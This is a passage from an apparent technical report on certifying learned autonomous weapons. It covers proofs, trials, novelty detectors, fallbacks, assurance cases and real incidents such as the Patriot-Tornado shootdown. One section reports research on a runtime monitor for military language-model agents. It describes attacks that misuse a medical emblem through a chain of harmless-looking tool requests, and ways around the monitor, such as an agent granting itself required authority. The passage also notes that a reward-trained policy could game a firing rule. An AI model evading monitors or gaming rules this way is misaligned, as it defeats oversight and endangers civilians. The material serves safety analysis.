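The same format would suit the guard post. The default could be to warn an approaching boat, with exceptions for boats that cannot respond. The final exception could be an order to hold fire on a crew that has surrendered.

The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, and the enforcement software gave the correct instruction every time. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds, during which a boat moving at 20 m/s travels about 1.5 m. But the test program supplied the conditions directly instead of relying on the robot's perception. The results therefore show that the software follows its rules, but not that a robot could tell a tired patient from an injured one. De Sanctis and colleagues also list incomplete rules as a threat to their findings.

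Operators can add or remove rules without changing the robot's main software. That is convenient in a clinic, but on a weapon it would also let someone delete the limit on force. Arkin's governor guarded against this by requiring permission from two people to change a constraint based on the law of war.

### Monitors for military language-model agents

Some violations show up only when a monitor combines several kinds of evidence. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built a monitor for language-model agents that do military staff work, such as arranging medical evacuations (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). These agents request actions through software tools and do not control weapons.

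In one scenario, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then edits the free text in the cargo list to mention ammunition and sends the aircraft across. Each request looks acceptable alone, but together they misuse the medical emblem. To catch this, the monitor has to combine a spatial check (whether the aircraft has crossed the line), a temporal check (whether it still holds the marking) and a semantic check (what the cargo text means).

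The monitor applies each request to a copy of the simulated world first, and carries it out only if the result passes. Kekatos and colleagues tested it on nine attacks and nine harmless sequences involving medical evacuation:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one check | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any two checks | 3 to 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
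| All three, doubtful cases go to an operator | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, doubtful cases refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A guardrail that judges each request separately | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In 400 randomised variations, the full monitor again missed no attacks and refused no harmless sequences, while the best pair of checks missed 27.7% of attacks. These are good results, but the same researchers designed both the attacks and the rules. The semantic check is a fixed list of words, so an attacker could defeat it by paraphrasing.

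Another experiment measured how the monitor affected the mission. A simple planner had to deliver a casualty's record quickly and had no information about the rules on sharing it. Without the monitor, the planner broke those rules in 77% of 400 runs and always delivered the record. With the monitor, it never broke them but delivered the record in only 85% of runs, as no permitted route existed in the others.

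The researchers also looked for ways around the monitor and found two faults. Three tools could place a record somewhere without passing the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. They fixed both, but a weapon could easily have similar faults. If the guard post's "disable" action fires the same gun at an engine, a shield that checks only "fire" would not stop the policy from using lethal force through "disable". If a rule allows a shot only after an attempt to disable the boat has failed, a policy trained by reward could learn to make a useless attempt and then fire.

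### Detecting new inputs

While all these monitors check actions, a novelty detector checks inputs and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the training data. There are three common types of novelty detector.

A distance detector measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples. If the fastest boat in the training data moved at 20 m/s, a boat moving at 24 m/s is 4 m/s outside the data. For camera images, engineers usually measure distance between the network's internal representations, because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. But a network trained to separate fishing boats from patrol craft may discard the detail that distinguishes a third kind of boat, so the detector may miss it.

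Density detectors estimate the probability density of each input and raise an alarm when it is low. They can fail badly when inputs have many variables. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are zero, but real inputs lie about 32 standard deviations from that point. An all-zero input would therefore raise no alarm, even though it is unlike anything in the data.

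The third type uses several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. Disagreement is a useful sign that the outputs are uncertain, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

A detector that examines one moment at a time can also miss a new sequence. A boat that slows to 10 m/s and later speeds up to 15 m/s looks ordinary at every moment, but that change of speed defeated the retrained policy in the simulated search.

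Better engineering cannot remove two further limits. The first follows from total variation, which caps how much the probability of any event, including an alarm, can differ between familiar and new inputs. For any detector:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation

Suppose the total variation distance between night images of familiar boats and night images of a new kind of boat is 0.3. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 35% of the new boats, no matter how its makers train it. Only a better sensor, or more observations of each boat, can raise that limit.

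The other limit is that no training method can guarantee that a detector will respond correctly to new inputs without an assumption about what those inputs will be like, and a log of familiar inputs cannot provide one. For example, two harbours could produce identical training logs, with no hydrofoils in either. In the first harbour, hydrofoils are ferries that the policy would handle correctly, and in the second they are attack craft that it would misjudge. A detector trained on the log would respond to hydrofoils the same way in both, so it would either raise needless alarms in the first harbour or miss the danger in the second.

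### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when new inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 encounters are novel, and a detector catches 95% of those, with false alarms on 5% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, come from new inputs. The detector is still useful, because among encounters without an alarm the share of new inputs drops from 1% to about 0.05%. That improvement depends on the detector catching 95% of new inputs, a rate testers can measure only on new inputs they thought of. An opponent can also look for inputs that don't set off the alarm.

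Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, which the conformal method can set, but the detector then misses more of the cases it should flag. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, with the F-16 system, where false alarms are much less tolerable. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to make the system wait until about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. For the guard post, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the fallback does.

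### Holding fire

Most vehicles have a safe state to fall back to, such as stopping for a car or circling for an aeroplane. A weapon that guards people may have no such state, because people can die whether or not it fires.

Holding fire is the obvious choice if the only aim is to obey the last-resort rule. The gun can always hold fire, and doing so requires no judgement about the crew and never breaks a limit on force. The F-16 system has a similar priority. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that order proved critical to the system's acceptance. However, an F-16 pilot can still avoid the ground if the system does nothing, while the people behind the keep-out line may have no protection besides the gun.

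Suppose one of the 590 alarms is a real attack. Holding fire on all of them leaves that attack unopposed. If the policy keeps control instead and wrongly fires on 1% of the other 589 boats, it shoots at about six innocent crews. Holding fire is clearly better if the people behind the line can take shelter, but perhaps not if the attack would kill hundreds.

An attacker may also exploit the fallback. If the gun holds fire on unfamiliar boats, attackers can stop it from firing by making their boat look unfamiliar, perhaps by covering the hull with a tarpaulin. This is a good reason not to rely on the gun alone to defend the harbour. The fallback could also warn the boat, sound a siren on the quay, close a floating barrier and call a patrol boat. These steps help against an attack and do little harm if the boat turns out to carry a fishing crew.

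Another option is a fallback that can fire according to simple written rules. It would protect the harbour against some attackers, and inspectors could read the rules. But it would use lethal force in the encounters that the system interprets least reliably. For example, the simple rule about past steps would let the post shoot at the drifting fishing boat.

The monitor can fail too. The F-16 system does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on bad navigation data could fly the jet into the ground. At the guard post, switching off a failed monitor would leave the unverified policy controlling the gun. A monitor failure should therefore lock the gun, although this again leaves the harbour without the gun.

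### Passing the decision to a human

A human operator may notice what the policy misses. Someone who works in the harbour might recognise the boat, speak to its crew or realise that raised hands mean surrender. A person also takes responsibility for the shot. These are strong reasons to prefer handing control to an operator if there is enough time, a working link and someone able to judge.

The post can start its warning and call the operator immediately, so the two delays overlap. But if the boat is moving at 20 m/s, the operator still has less than 15 seconds to notice the alarm, understand the scene and decide. At 5 m/s the operator has a full minute, so a handover is much more realistic for slow boats. The F-16 instructor saw the danger but could not control the student's jet, and three radio calls did not bring it out of the dive.

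The base rate also affects the operator. With ten boats a day, one post produces an alarm about every 1.7 days, and only one in six is real. An operator covering 100 such posts would receive about 59 alarms a day. After dozens of false alarms, it would be natural to approve the policy's proposal without looking closely. The monitor can make this less likely by giving the reason for each alarm. Kekatos and colleagues require every refusal to name the rule and the evidence behind it. The operator also needs live video and sound, because someone who sees only a distance and a speed has little basis for overruling the policy.

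Many safety systems let the operator switch them off, and F-16 pilots trusted theirs more because they had that option. On a weapon, an off switch would let a tired or frightened operator remove the limit on force. Designers could instead let the operator stop any shot at any time, but require a second person's approval to fire a shot that the monitor has blocked. Getting approval would slow the response, and in a fast attack there might be no time for it.

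An opponent can also jam the link, or send more unfamiliar boats at once than the operator can assess. If the post fires when no answer comes, an opponent who jams the link can make it fire without human judgement. If it holds fire, jamming disables the gun. A handover therefore still needs an automatic fallback, and someone has to choose it before the weapon goes into use.

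## Assumptions that fail when inputs are new

Whoever chooses the guard post's fallback in advance has to guess what will be happening when the fallback takes over. Proofs and trial counts depend on similar guesses, which a certificate lists as its assumptions. A new input can make one assumption false and leave the others true, and the damage depends on which assumption fails.

### Inputs outside the certified set

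Proofs about a network, reachability proofs, barrier certificates and shields each cover a stated range of inputs. Trials have no stated range, but their bounds apply only to the kinds of encounter that testers sampled. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a model's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. They consider this a particular problem for government systems in contested environments.

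A proof doesn't show how a network will behave on inputs outside the set it covers. The small network that provably held fire on boats up to 20 m/s fired on one at 24 m/s, but another network with the same proof might hold fire at any speed.

For a measured quantity such as speed, the post can detect the breach by comparing each reading with the limit. If a boat is already doing 24 m/s when the sensors first detect it, the comparison reveals the breach at once. If the boat instead approaches at 20 m/s, receives its warning at 340 m and then accelerates to 30 m/s, the comparison comes too late, because the boat covers the remaining 240 m in 8 seconds and the warning takes 12.

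The same check is almost useless for camera images. Local robustness proofs cover only tiny sets of images, and almost every picture from the harbour would fall outside them, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

Part of the timing proof still holds for a faster boat. If the warning begins at 340 m and the boat's top speed is V m/s, the boat can be no closer than 340 − 12V metres when the warning finishes. At 20 m/s that is 100 m, which is on the keep-out line. At 22 m/s it is 76 m, so the boat may get 24 m past the line. Each extra metre per second reduces the guaranteed distance by 12 m, and a certificate could state this in advance. A tiny change in speed, however, can switch a network's decision from "hold" to "fire", so the proof about the policy itself still shows only that the constraint holds for inputs inside the set.

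### Features that change their meaning

During training, a policy learns how features of its input, such as a boat's speed or whether it shows lights, relate to outcomes in the data. It approximates P(y | x), the probability that an input x has the meaning y, for example that the boat is hostile. A proof about which inputs lead to "fire" involves only x, and so does a novelty detector. If P(y | x) changes after training, the proof remains valid and the detector raises no alarm, but the policy fires on the wrong boats.

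Suppose that during data collection ten boats a month approached the harbour without lights, and eight of them were hostile. The policy will treat a lack of lights as strong evidence of an attack. Then a war begins, the port orders a blackout, and fishing boats make 200 trips a month without lights. If the number of hostile boats stays at eight, the hostile share of unlit boats drops from 80% to about 4%, even though each unlit boat looks the same as before.

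A policy can also rely on a feature that indicates the right action only in training. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks an agent has learned to reach the goal square on a grid, when it has really learned to reach green squares. If the goal was green throughout training and testing, no test would reveal the difference.

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a documented case of an input whose meaning had changed, although it involved no autonomous weapon. Planners chose the target with help from Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

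Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently divided the school from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore kept its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was entered into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day of the war.

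According to the officials, some staff at U.S. Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The planning had also left less room for human checks. Work on target lists that once took hours took several minutes, and Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site.

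The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The press accounts are reasonable evidence that an outdated label can pass several stages of review. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, and they can't show what a learned policy would have done with the same label.

The change at Minab was visible in commercial satellite images for years. Only a source that does not copy the old label can reveal this kind of breach. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* mentions a proposal from targeting experts to automatically check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. The article also describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine in which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor. That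 would make such checks more important, because a person might see the target only after the system had begun to act on it.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

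In the harbour, the blackout can be detected from the number of dark boats, though not from any single one. Seven a day instead of one every three days would stand out within a night or two, but by then the weapon might already have attacked a fishing crew. The certificate still supports the claim that the policy responds to darkness as certified, and that darkness meant what the certifiers assumed when someone last checked. The date of that check matters. If 1% of the sites in a database change their use each year, nearly 10% of the labels will be wrong after ten years without a check. A certificate could therefore give each label an expiry date.

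### A false picture of the scene

Closed-loop proofs, shields, monitors and the proofs about ethical choice all rely on sensor readings or labels to describe the scene. Some proofs allow for numerical measurement errors up to a limit, but that allowance doesn't cover mistaking one kind of object for another.

The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system made such mistakes during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when it fired on two aircraft from its own side and killed three crew members. Patriot followed rules written by engineers, not a learned policy. One of the aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the error arose.

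Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. The rules for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. Its transponder didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted identification mode because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew's display then showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and with about a minute to decide, they fired.

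A missing reply can mean an enemy or a broken transponder, and which is more likely depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If one transponder in 100 had failed, about 410 friendly flights would have been silent. The board noted that the encrypted identification mode had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

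The operators' experience had a similar gap. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

This evidence is much firmer than the evidence on Minab, because the British investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. It shows that rules an inspector can read do not protect against a false input. It is little help in estimating how often a learned classifier would make the same kind of mistake.

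The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A better link to headquarters would probably also have helped the crew notice the error, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The useful warning signs are therefore an object whose behaviour stops fitting its label and a second source that disagrees with the first.

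After the inquiry, a senior RAF commander recommended that every aircrew test its transponder with a controller after take-off. Staff could test the guard post similarly by having a harbour launch approach it each day and comparing the post's readings with the launch's true position. This would expose a misaligned radar, but not a tendency to misidentify a kind of boat that the harbour doesn't own.

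Investigators also need a record of what the post perceived. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a wrong action alone does not reveal whether the post misperceived the scene, reasoned badly about it or chose badly among its options. When perception fails, the proof still shows that the post obeys the constraint, but only in the scene as its sensors report it.

### Failures that happen together

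The bound from clean trials assumes that encounters are independent, and many estimates of risk across a fleet assume that weapons fail independently. But weapons that share a design and training tend to share faults, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that this could cause "coherent failures" across a whole force at once.

Suppose a navy has 100 guard posts, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of violating the constraint on a given day. An average of 0.1 posts violate it each day whether or not the failures are independent, but independence greatly changes how likely many posts are to fail on the same day. If the posts fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on a given day is less than one in ten quadrillion. If they always fail together, all 100 fail on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

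Even with shared weights, 100 identical posts that meet unrelated boats may well have independent encounters, and a trial at one post is evidence about all of them. This is an advantage over human guards, whose habits differ. The danger is that many posts could fail together when they receive the same new input at once, such as a fog bank along the coast, a new model of boat on sale in every port, or a camera update that changes every image.

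A large number of encounters can also make a low error rate unacceptable, even without a common cause. With 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units, there were up to 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a unit. If each pairing counts as an encounter, two mistaken engagements give an error rate below one in a million. The true rate was higher, since no unit could have observed every flight. The Defense Science Board likewise says that very unlikely failures become a real risk over millions of observations.

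The first violation can serve as a warning to the other posts. At ten boats a day each, 100 posts meet about 42 boats an hour, so it matters whether someone can stop all the posts within minutes or only the next morning. A coordinated attack would not allow even those minutes. The average number of violations can still be calculated without independence, provided the rate for each post is right. In trials, testers can still claim a weaker bound by counting each group of related encounters as one.

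### Opponents who adapt

Bounds from trials, importance weights, conformal prediction and searches for the most likely failure all assume some pattern of traffic, which an opponent doesn't have to follow.

Suppose one in 1,000 possible approaches makes the post violate the constraint. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a simulator who tries 3,000 approaches at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. At a tenth of a second per run, the search takes five minutes. The attacker can then use that approach every time, so the violation rate in those encounters is close to 100%, even though it is still 0.1% for ordinary traffic. Random search is also far less efficient than the training that produced the adversarial policies that beat strong Go programs.

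An enemy may even want the post to break the last-resort constraint, because public anger over a dead fishing crew might force the navy to switch the post off. The enemy could try to provoke such a killing without coming near the harbour, for instance by feeding a fishing boat false satellite positions so that it steers for the keep-out line.

Attackers who experiment on the real post leave traces. Boats approach, turn back after the warning and return at a slightly different speed or angle, or the same rare manoeuvre appears several times in a week. Someone who reviews the logs might notice this before an attack, unless the attackers experimented only on a stolen copy.

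Worst-case proofs, such as the barrier for the guard post, still hold against an adaptive opponent who stays within their physical limits, even one who knows every weight in the network. If traffic is trying to defeat the post, bounds from trials no longer hold.

### States that the policy brings about

A policy can also produce its own new inputs, an effect called policy-induced shift. Suppose the human guards in the training log always warned a boat before it came within 340 m, so the log contains no unwarned boats at 300 m. If the policy misses one warning, it soon faces a combination of distance and warning time that is not in its training data, even though the boat and the weather are ordinary.

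This affects any certificate based on how well the policy matches a log of somebody else's decisions. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the guard's choice at any one step, measured on states that the guards produced. If a departure had no further effect, an encounter of T steps would contain εT errors on average. In the worst case, the first departure leads to unfamiliar states in which every later choice is wrong as well. An error at the first step then causes T errors, one at the second step causes T − 1, and so on, so the average is at most:

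ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and 60 one-second decisions, the simple estimate is 0.06 errors per encounter, and the worst case is 1.83. This gap is the compounding error of imitation learning, and it is why a policy can match the guards' decisions 99.9% of the time on their own log and still perform badly when it is in control.

One remedy for policy-induced shift is to let the learned policy act, have an expert label the states it reaches, and train again on the larger data set. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, argue that most such remedies require an expert on call or repeated runs in a simulator, which may be too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. They propose a control design with guarantees against both this shift and errors in the physics model.

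The design has two layers. The upper layer is a policy that learns to match both the expert's action at each recorded state and how that action would change if the state were slightly different. This gives it some guidance for recovering from small errors. The lower layer needs no training. It predicts the system's motion from a known model, compares the prediction with the actual motion, attributes the difference to forces missing from the model, and adds a smoothed correction to the policy's command.

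The guarantee concerns the average distance between the real system and the expert's path, taken at the moment when it is largest. This distance is at most the sum of two parts:

total gap ≤ gap from imperfect imitation + gap from unmodelled forces

Gahlawat and colleagues derive a bound for each part. The bound on the imitation part shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The bound on the other part does not depend on n.

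Both bounds assume that the expert's control is stable, meaning that it makes nearby paths converge at a known rate, so old errors fade. For example, if every deviation halves each second and the policy adds a new deviation of size e each second, the total never exceeds e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e. Engineers also need smooth policies and a known limit on how strongly the unmodelled forces can grow. In its current form, the combined guarantee measures distance from the recorded demonstrations, not from everything the expert might do.

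The only test was a simulation of a system with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations. The unmodelled forces destabilised the system under the learned policy alone, but with both layers the gap stayed bounded in a set of 100 runs. This supports the theory on a small problem. The design might suit the guard post's aiming, where commands vary smoothly, but not the decision to fire, which jumps from no to yes. Staying close to the expert also doesn't make force a last resort unless the expert treated it as one.

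Policy-induced shift is often easy to detect. An unwarned boat closer than 340 m is a clear sign that the post has already made a mistake, although by then it may be too late for a full warning. Closed-loop proofs remain valid under this shift because they follow the policy's actions from step to step. Bounds from live trials of the same frozen policy also remain valid, since those trials include the states the policy creates.

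A policy can also change its surroundings slowly. If the post warns every passing fishing boat, crews may start to ignore the warnings. The post's own behaviour would then make the 12-second response time wrong, and results from trials in the first month would no longer hold in the second year.

### A requirement that no longer fits

Every certificate assumes that its requirement still expresses what people want. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed their rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command reached the same conclusion. The British inquiry counted those rules among the causes because they weren't robust enough to keep a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and then attacked in self-defence. A correct proof that the battery would always follow its rules would not have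 prevented the two airmen's deaths.

The guard post could fail in a similar way. Suppose a ferry catches fire outside the harbour, and the captain heads for the quay at full speed to get 200 passengers ashore. He ignores the warning, so the post disables the ferry's engine, and the ferry burns 150 m from land. The post has not violated the last-resort constraint, which limits only the action "fire". The engineers had listed disabling as a less harmful measure, which was true for nearly every boat they had in mind.

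A runtime monitor can't detect this breach because it checks actions against the same requirement. Engineers could get a partial warning by running both versions of the last-resort rule, the one about past steps and the one about remaining alternatives, and sending disagreements to a person. This would miss the ferry case, because the post never fires and so violates neither version. A harbour master listening to the radio might understand the situation in seconds, but could act only if the post provides a way to intervene. Otherwise the mistake emerges in a later review. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. The proof still shows only that the post does what the written requirement demands.

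### Whether a certificate can cover unknown inputs

One could argue from these failures that no certificate can cover unknown inputs, because every certificate depends on assumptions about inputs and an unknown input may break any of them. Gahlawat and colleagues accept a version of this argument, even though their own design comes with guarantees. They consider it infeasible, without further assumptions, to guarantee in advance how a learned model will perform beyond its training data.

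The argument is too strong because it doesn't separate what the policy will do from whether that action is right. The weights are frozen, so the output is already fixed for every possible sensor reading, including readings nobody has seen. But an engineer can't calculate what situation in the harbour a reading will correspond to. A limit that depends only on the weapon's own actions can therefore hold for all inputs. The last-resort constraint also depends on whether the boat threatens life and whether a lesser measure would work, so the weights alone can't guarantee that it holds for all inputs.

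Physical limits are the simplest example. Suppose the gun's magazine holds three rounds and only a person can reload it, while a steel stop keeps the barrel from turning towards the ferry pier. Whatever the camera records, the post fires at most three rounds before someone reloads, and it never aims at the pier. These limits hold regardless of the training data, the boats or the enemy, as long as the stop doesn't break and the pier stays where it is.

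A narrow operating envelope reduces the number of unknown inputs. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If batteries hold their fire along such a route, a failed transponder no longer puts an aircraft there at risk, and nobody needs to foresee why it failed. But an enemy might use the corridor, and a damaged aircraft might not reach it. A port could similarly unlock the guard post's gun only when the harbour is closed to civilian traffic, though a fishing boat with a dead engine could still drift in.

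The remaining option is a conservative default, under which the post holds fire unless an input passes every one of a list of positive tests. This works well for excessive speeds, hulls that a detector recognises as strange, and states the policy has never visited. It fails when a new situation looks familiar. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, the school had a valid-looking entry in the database, and the dark fishing boats match the attackers in the training log. Holding fire also leaves the harbour exposed to attackers who make themselves look unfamiliar.

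Very low risks are sometimes certified without enough tests to confirm them. Sparrow and colleagues note that armed forces field systems containing explosives or propellants after analyses put the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in 10 million. Such an analysis is persuasive when engineers understand the physical causes of failure. They can similarly use a boat's engine and hull to justify an upper limit on its speed. But they have no comparable theory for setting an upper limit on how often a dark boat will turn out to carry a fishing crew.

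Contrary to the pessimists, a navy can therefore certify a limit on total force, such as that the post will fire no more than three rounds, whatever happens. The pessimists are right that it can't certify in the same way that each round will be a last resort. The value of a limit on rounds depends on the weapon. Three rounds from a small gun may do limited harm, but a single Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado.

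| Assumption | Certificates affected | Warning sign | Surviving claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certified input set contains what the weapon meets | Proofs, shields and trial bounds | A measurement outside its stated range; no practical check for most images | The constraint holds for inputs inside the set |
| Features keep their meaning | Trial bounds, and any proof whose requirement depends on what a feature means | An independent source contradicts the label, or a once-rare feature becomes common | The policy responds to the feature as certified |
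| Perception reports the true state | Closed-loop proofs, shields and monitors | Sensors disagree, or an object's behaviour stops fitting its label | The constraint holds in the scene as the sensors report it |
| Errors are independent | Trial bounds and estimates of fleet risk | Similar failures at several posts within a short time | The average number of violations, and a weaker bound that counts related trials as one |
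| The opponent does not adapt | Trial bounds, importance weights and conformal prediction | Repeated probing, or a rare manoeuvre that recurs | Trial bounds for ordinary traffic, and worst-case proofs within physical limits |
| The policy's actions keep it in familiar states | Accuracy on an expert's log | A state the expert would have avoided, such as an unwarned boat inside 340 m | Closed-loop proofs and live trials of the same policy |
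| The requirement still fits the situation | All | Two versions of the rule disagree, or a person objects | The weapon does what the written requirement demands |

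## Combining the evidence and approving a weapon

The guard post's developers might have a proof about the network, a search that found no violations, 3,000 clean trials and a working monitor. The authority that approves the weapon still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the post fire. Because each piece of evidence covers different encounters and depends on different assumptions, engineers connect the pieces in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from the evidence to a claim about the system and states its assumptions.

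### Claims, evidence and argument

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) divide the case for licensing a system into three parts: an explicit claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Broad claims depend on narrower ones. In their example, the claim that an aircraft will not crash into obstacles depends on the claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight.

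Evidence about a system can come from how developers built it or from proofs and tests of the finished product. Safety engineers in aviation, medicine and civil engineering adopted assurance cases when systems grew more complex and evidence about the development process no longer seemed enough. Evidence about the development process is especially weak for a learned policy, because careful training can still produce a network that relies on the wrong cue.

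### A short case for the guard post

Suppose the developers claim that the post, in this harbour and by day, fires on a boat only as a last resort. They could support that with four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The post never fires until a warning has run for 12 seconds | Proof of the monitor's code | The tracker does not confuse two boats |
| Each warning finishes before the boat can reach the line | Barrier proof | Sensors detect boats at 400 m; no boat exceeds 20 m/s |
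| When the post fires, the boat threatens life and lesser measures would fail | Search without a violation; 3,000 clean trials | Traffic resembles the trials; reviewers recognise violations |
| The post holds fire on unfamiliar boats | Tests of the novelty detector; proof that an alarm locks the gun | Unfamiliar boats look unfamiliar to the detector |

The two timing claims have the strongest support, but a post could satisfy both and still shoot a crew that had surrendered. The third claim is closest to the last-resort constraint, but it rests on trials that may not include the next kind of boat the post encounters. The detector is meant to flag boats that the trials didn't cover.

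Its contribution can be estimated. If 2% of encounters are of a kind missing from the trials, the 3,000 clean trials guarantee only that the violation rate is below about 2.1%. Now suppose the detector catches 95% of those encounters and locks the gun. The bound becomes:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 0.05 × 100% ≈ 0.2%

This is a tenfold improvement, but the 95% was measured on new boats that the testers thought of. If the detector catches only half of the new boats they didn't think of, the bound is about 1.1%.

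The table also shows where two pieces of evidence could fail together. If the tracker swaps two boats, the monitor registers one boat's warning as given to the other, and the trial log may record a shot at the unwarned boat as justified. Doubts also add up, so an assessor who is 95% sure of each of the six assumptions may be only 70% sure that all six hold.

The table doesn't cover boats that look familiar but whose appearance now means something different, such as fishing boats that sail without lights during a wartime blackout. The developers can add a daily check on traffic or limit the claim to peacetime. Because they want approval, they have a reason to overlook such gaps, so a separate team should try to refute each row.

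### Licensing one task at a time

Tate and colleagues compare approval to a driver's licence, which permits some vehicles and purposes but not others. The authority would license a system for particular missions and environments, under a particular plan for how people will use it. They say this provides enough assurance for the purpose at hand, though not proof beyond all doubt.

Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later ones could add stronger winds or obstacles, but not both until the drone has a general licence. The same caution applies to the guard post, because good results at night and good results in rain do not establish good results on a rainy night. Five conditions that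 can each be easy or hard make 32 combinations.

The comparison with drivers is imperfect because examiners can assume that a driver who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in a different coat, but they have much less reason to assume this about a network. Each extension of a network's licence therefore needs its own evidence.

The post's first licence could let it warn boats while the gun stays locked. The policy would still propose actions, and reviewers could judge every shot it would have fired. In 300 days the navy would collect 3,000 real encounters this way. Later licences could let the post disable boats, then fire with an operator's approval, and finally fire without that approval.

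### Turning assumptions into enforced conditions

A certificate can state that no boat exceeds 20 m/s, but a monitor may detect a faster boat too late. The navy could lay a floating barrier with staggered gaps, so that boats have to weave through and cannot reach 20 m/s. The speed limit then depends on the barrier being in place, which someone can check every morning.

Limits on place work similarly. A gun bolted to a quay can't be used by accident in a harbour that its certificate doesn't cover. On a patrol vessel, a lock could enable the gun only inside a surveyed area, although an opponent might defeat the lock by spoofing the satellite signal.

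A time limit on permission to fire restricts how long an outdated assumption can cause harm. Suppose permission expires every 24 hours, and an officer can renew it only after confirming that the port's traffic and lighting rules are unchanged. In the blackout, the post would meet about seven unlit fishing boats before the next check, instead of 200 in a month.

Limits on target type are harder to enforce than limits that a clock or a lock can impose, because they depend on recognising the type. If the post may fire only on uncrewed boats, it no longer has to judge a crew's intentions, but it does have to detect whether a boat has a crew.

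U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, makes some of these limits policy. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator.

### Testing and senior review in the United States

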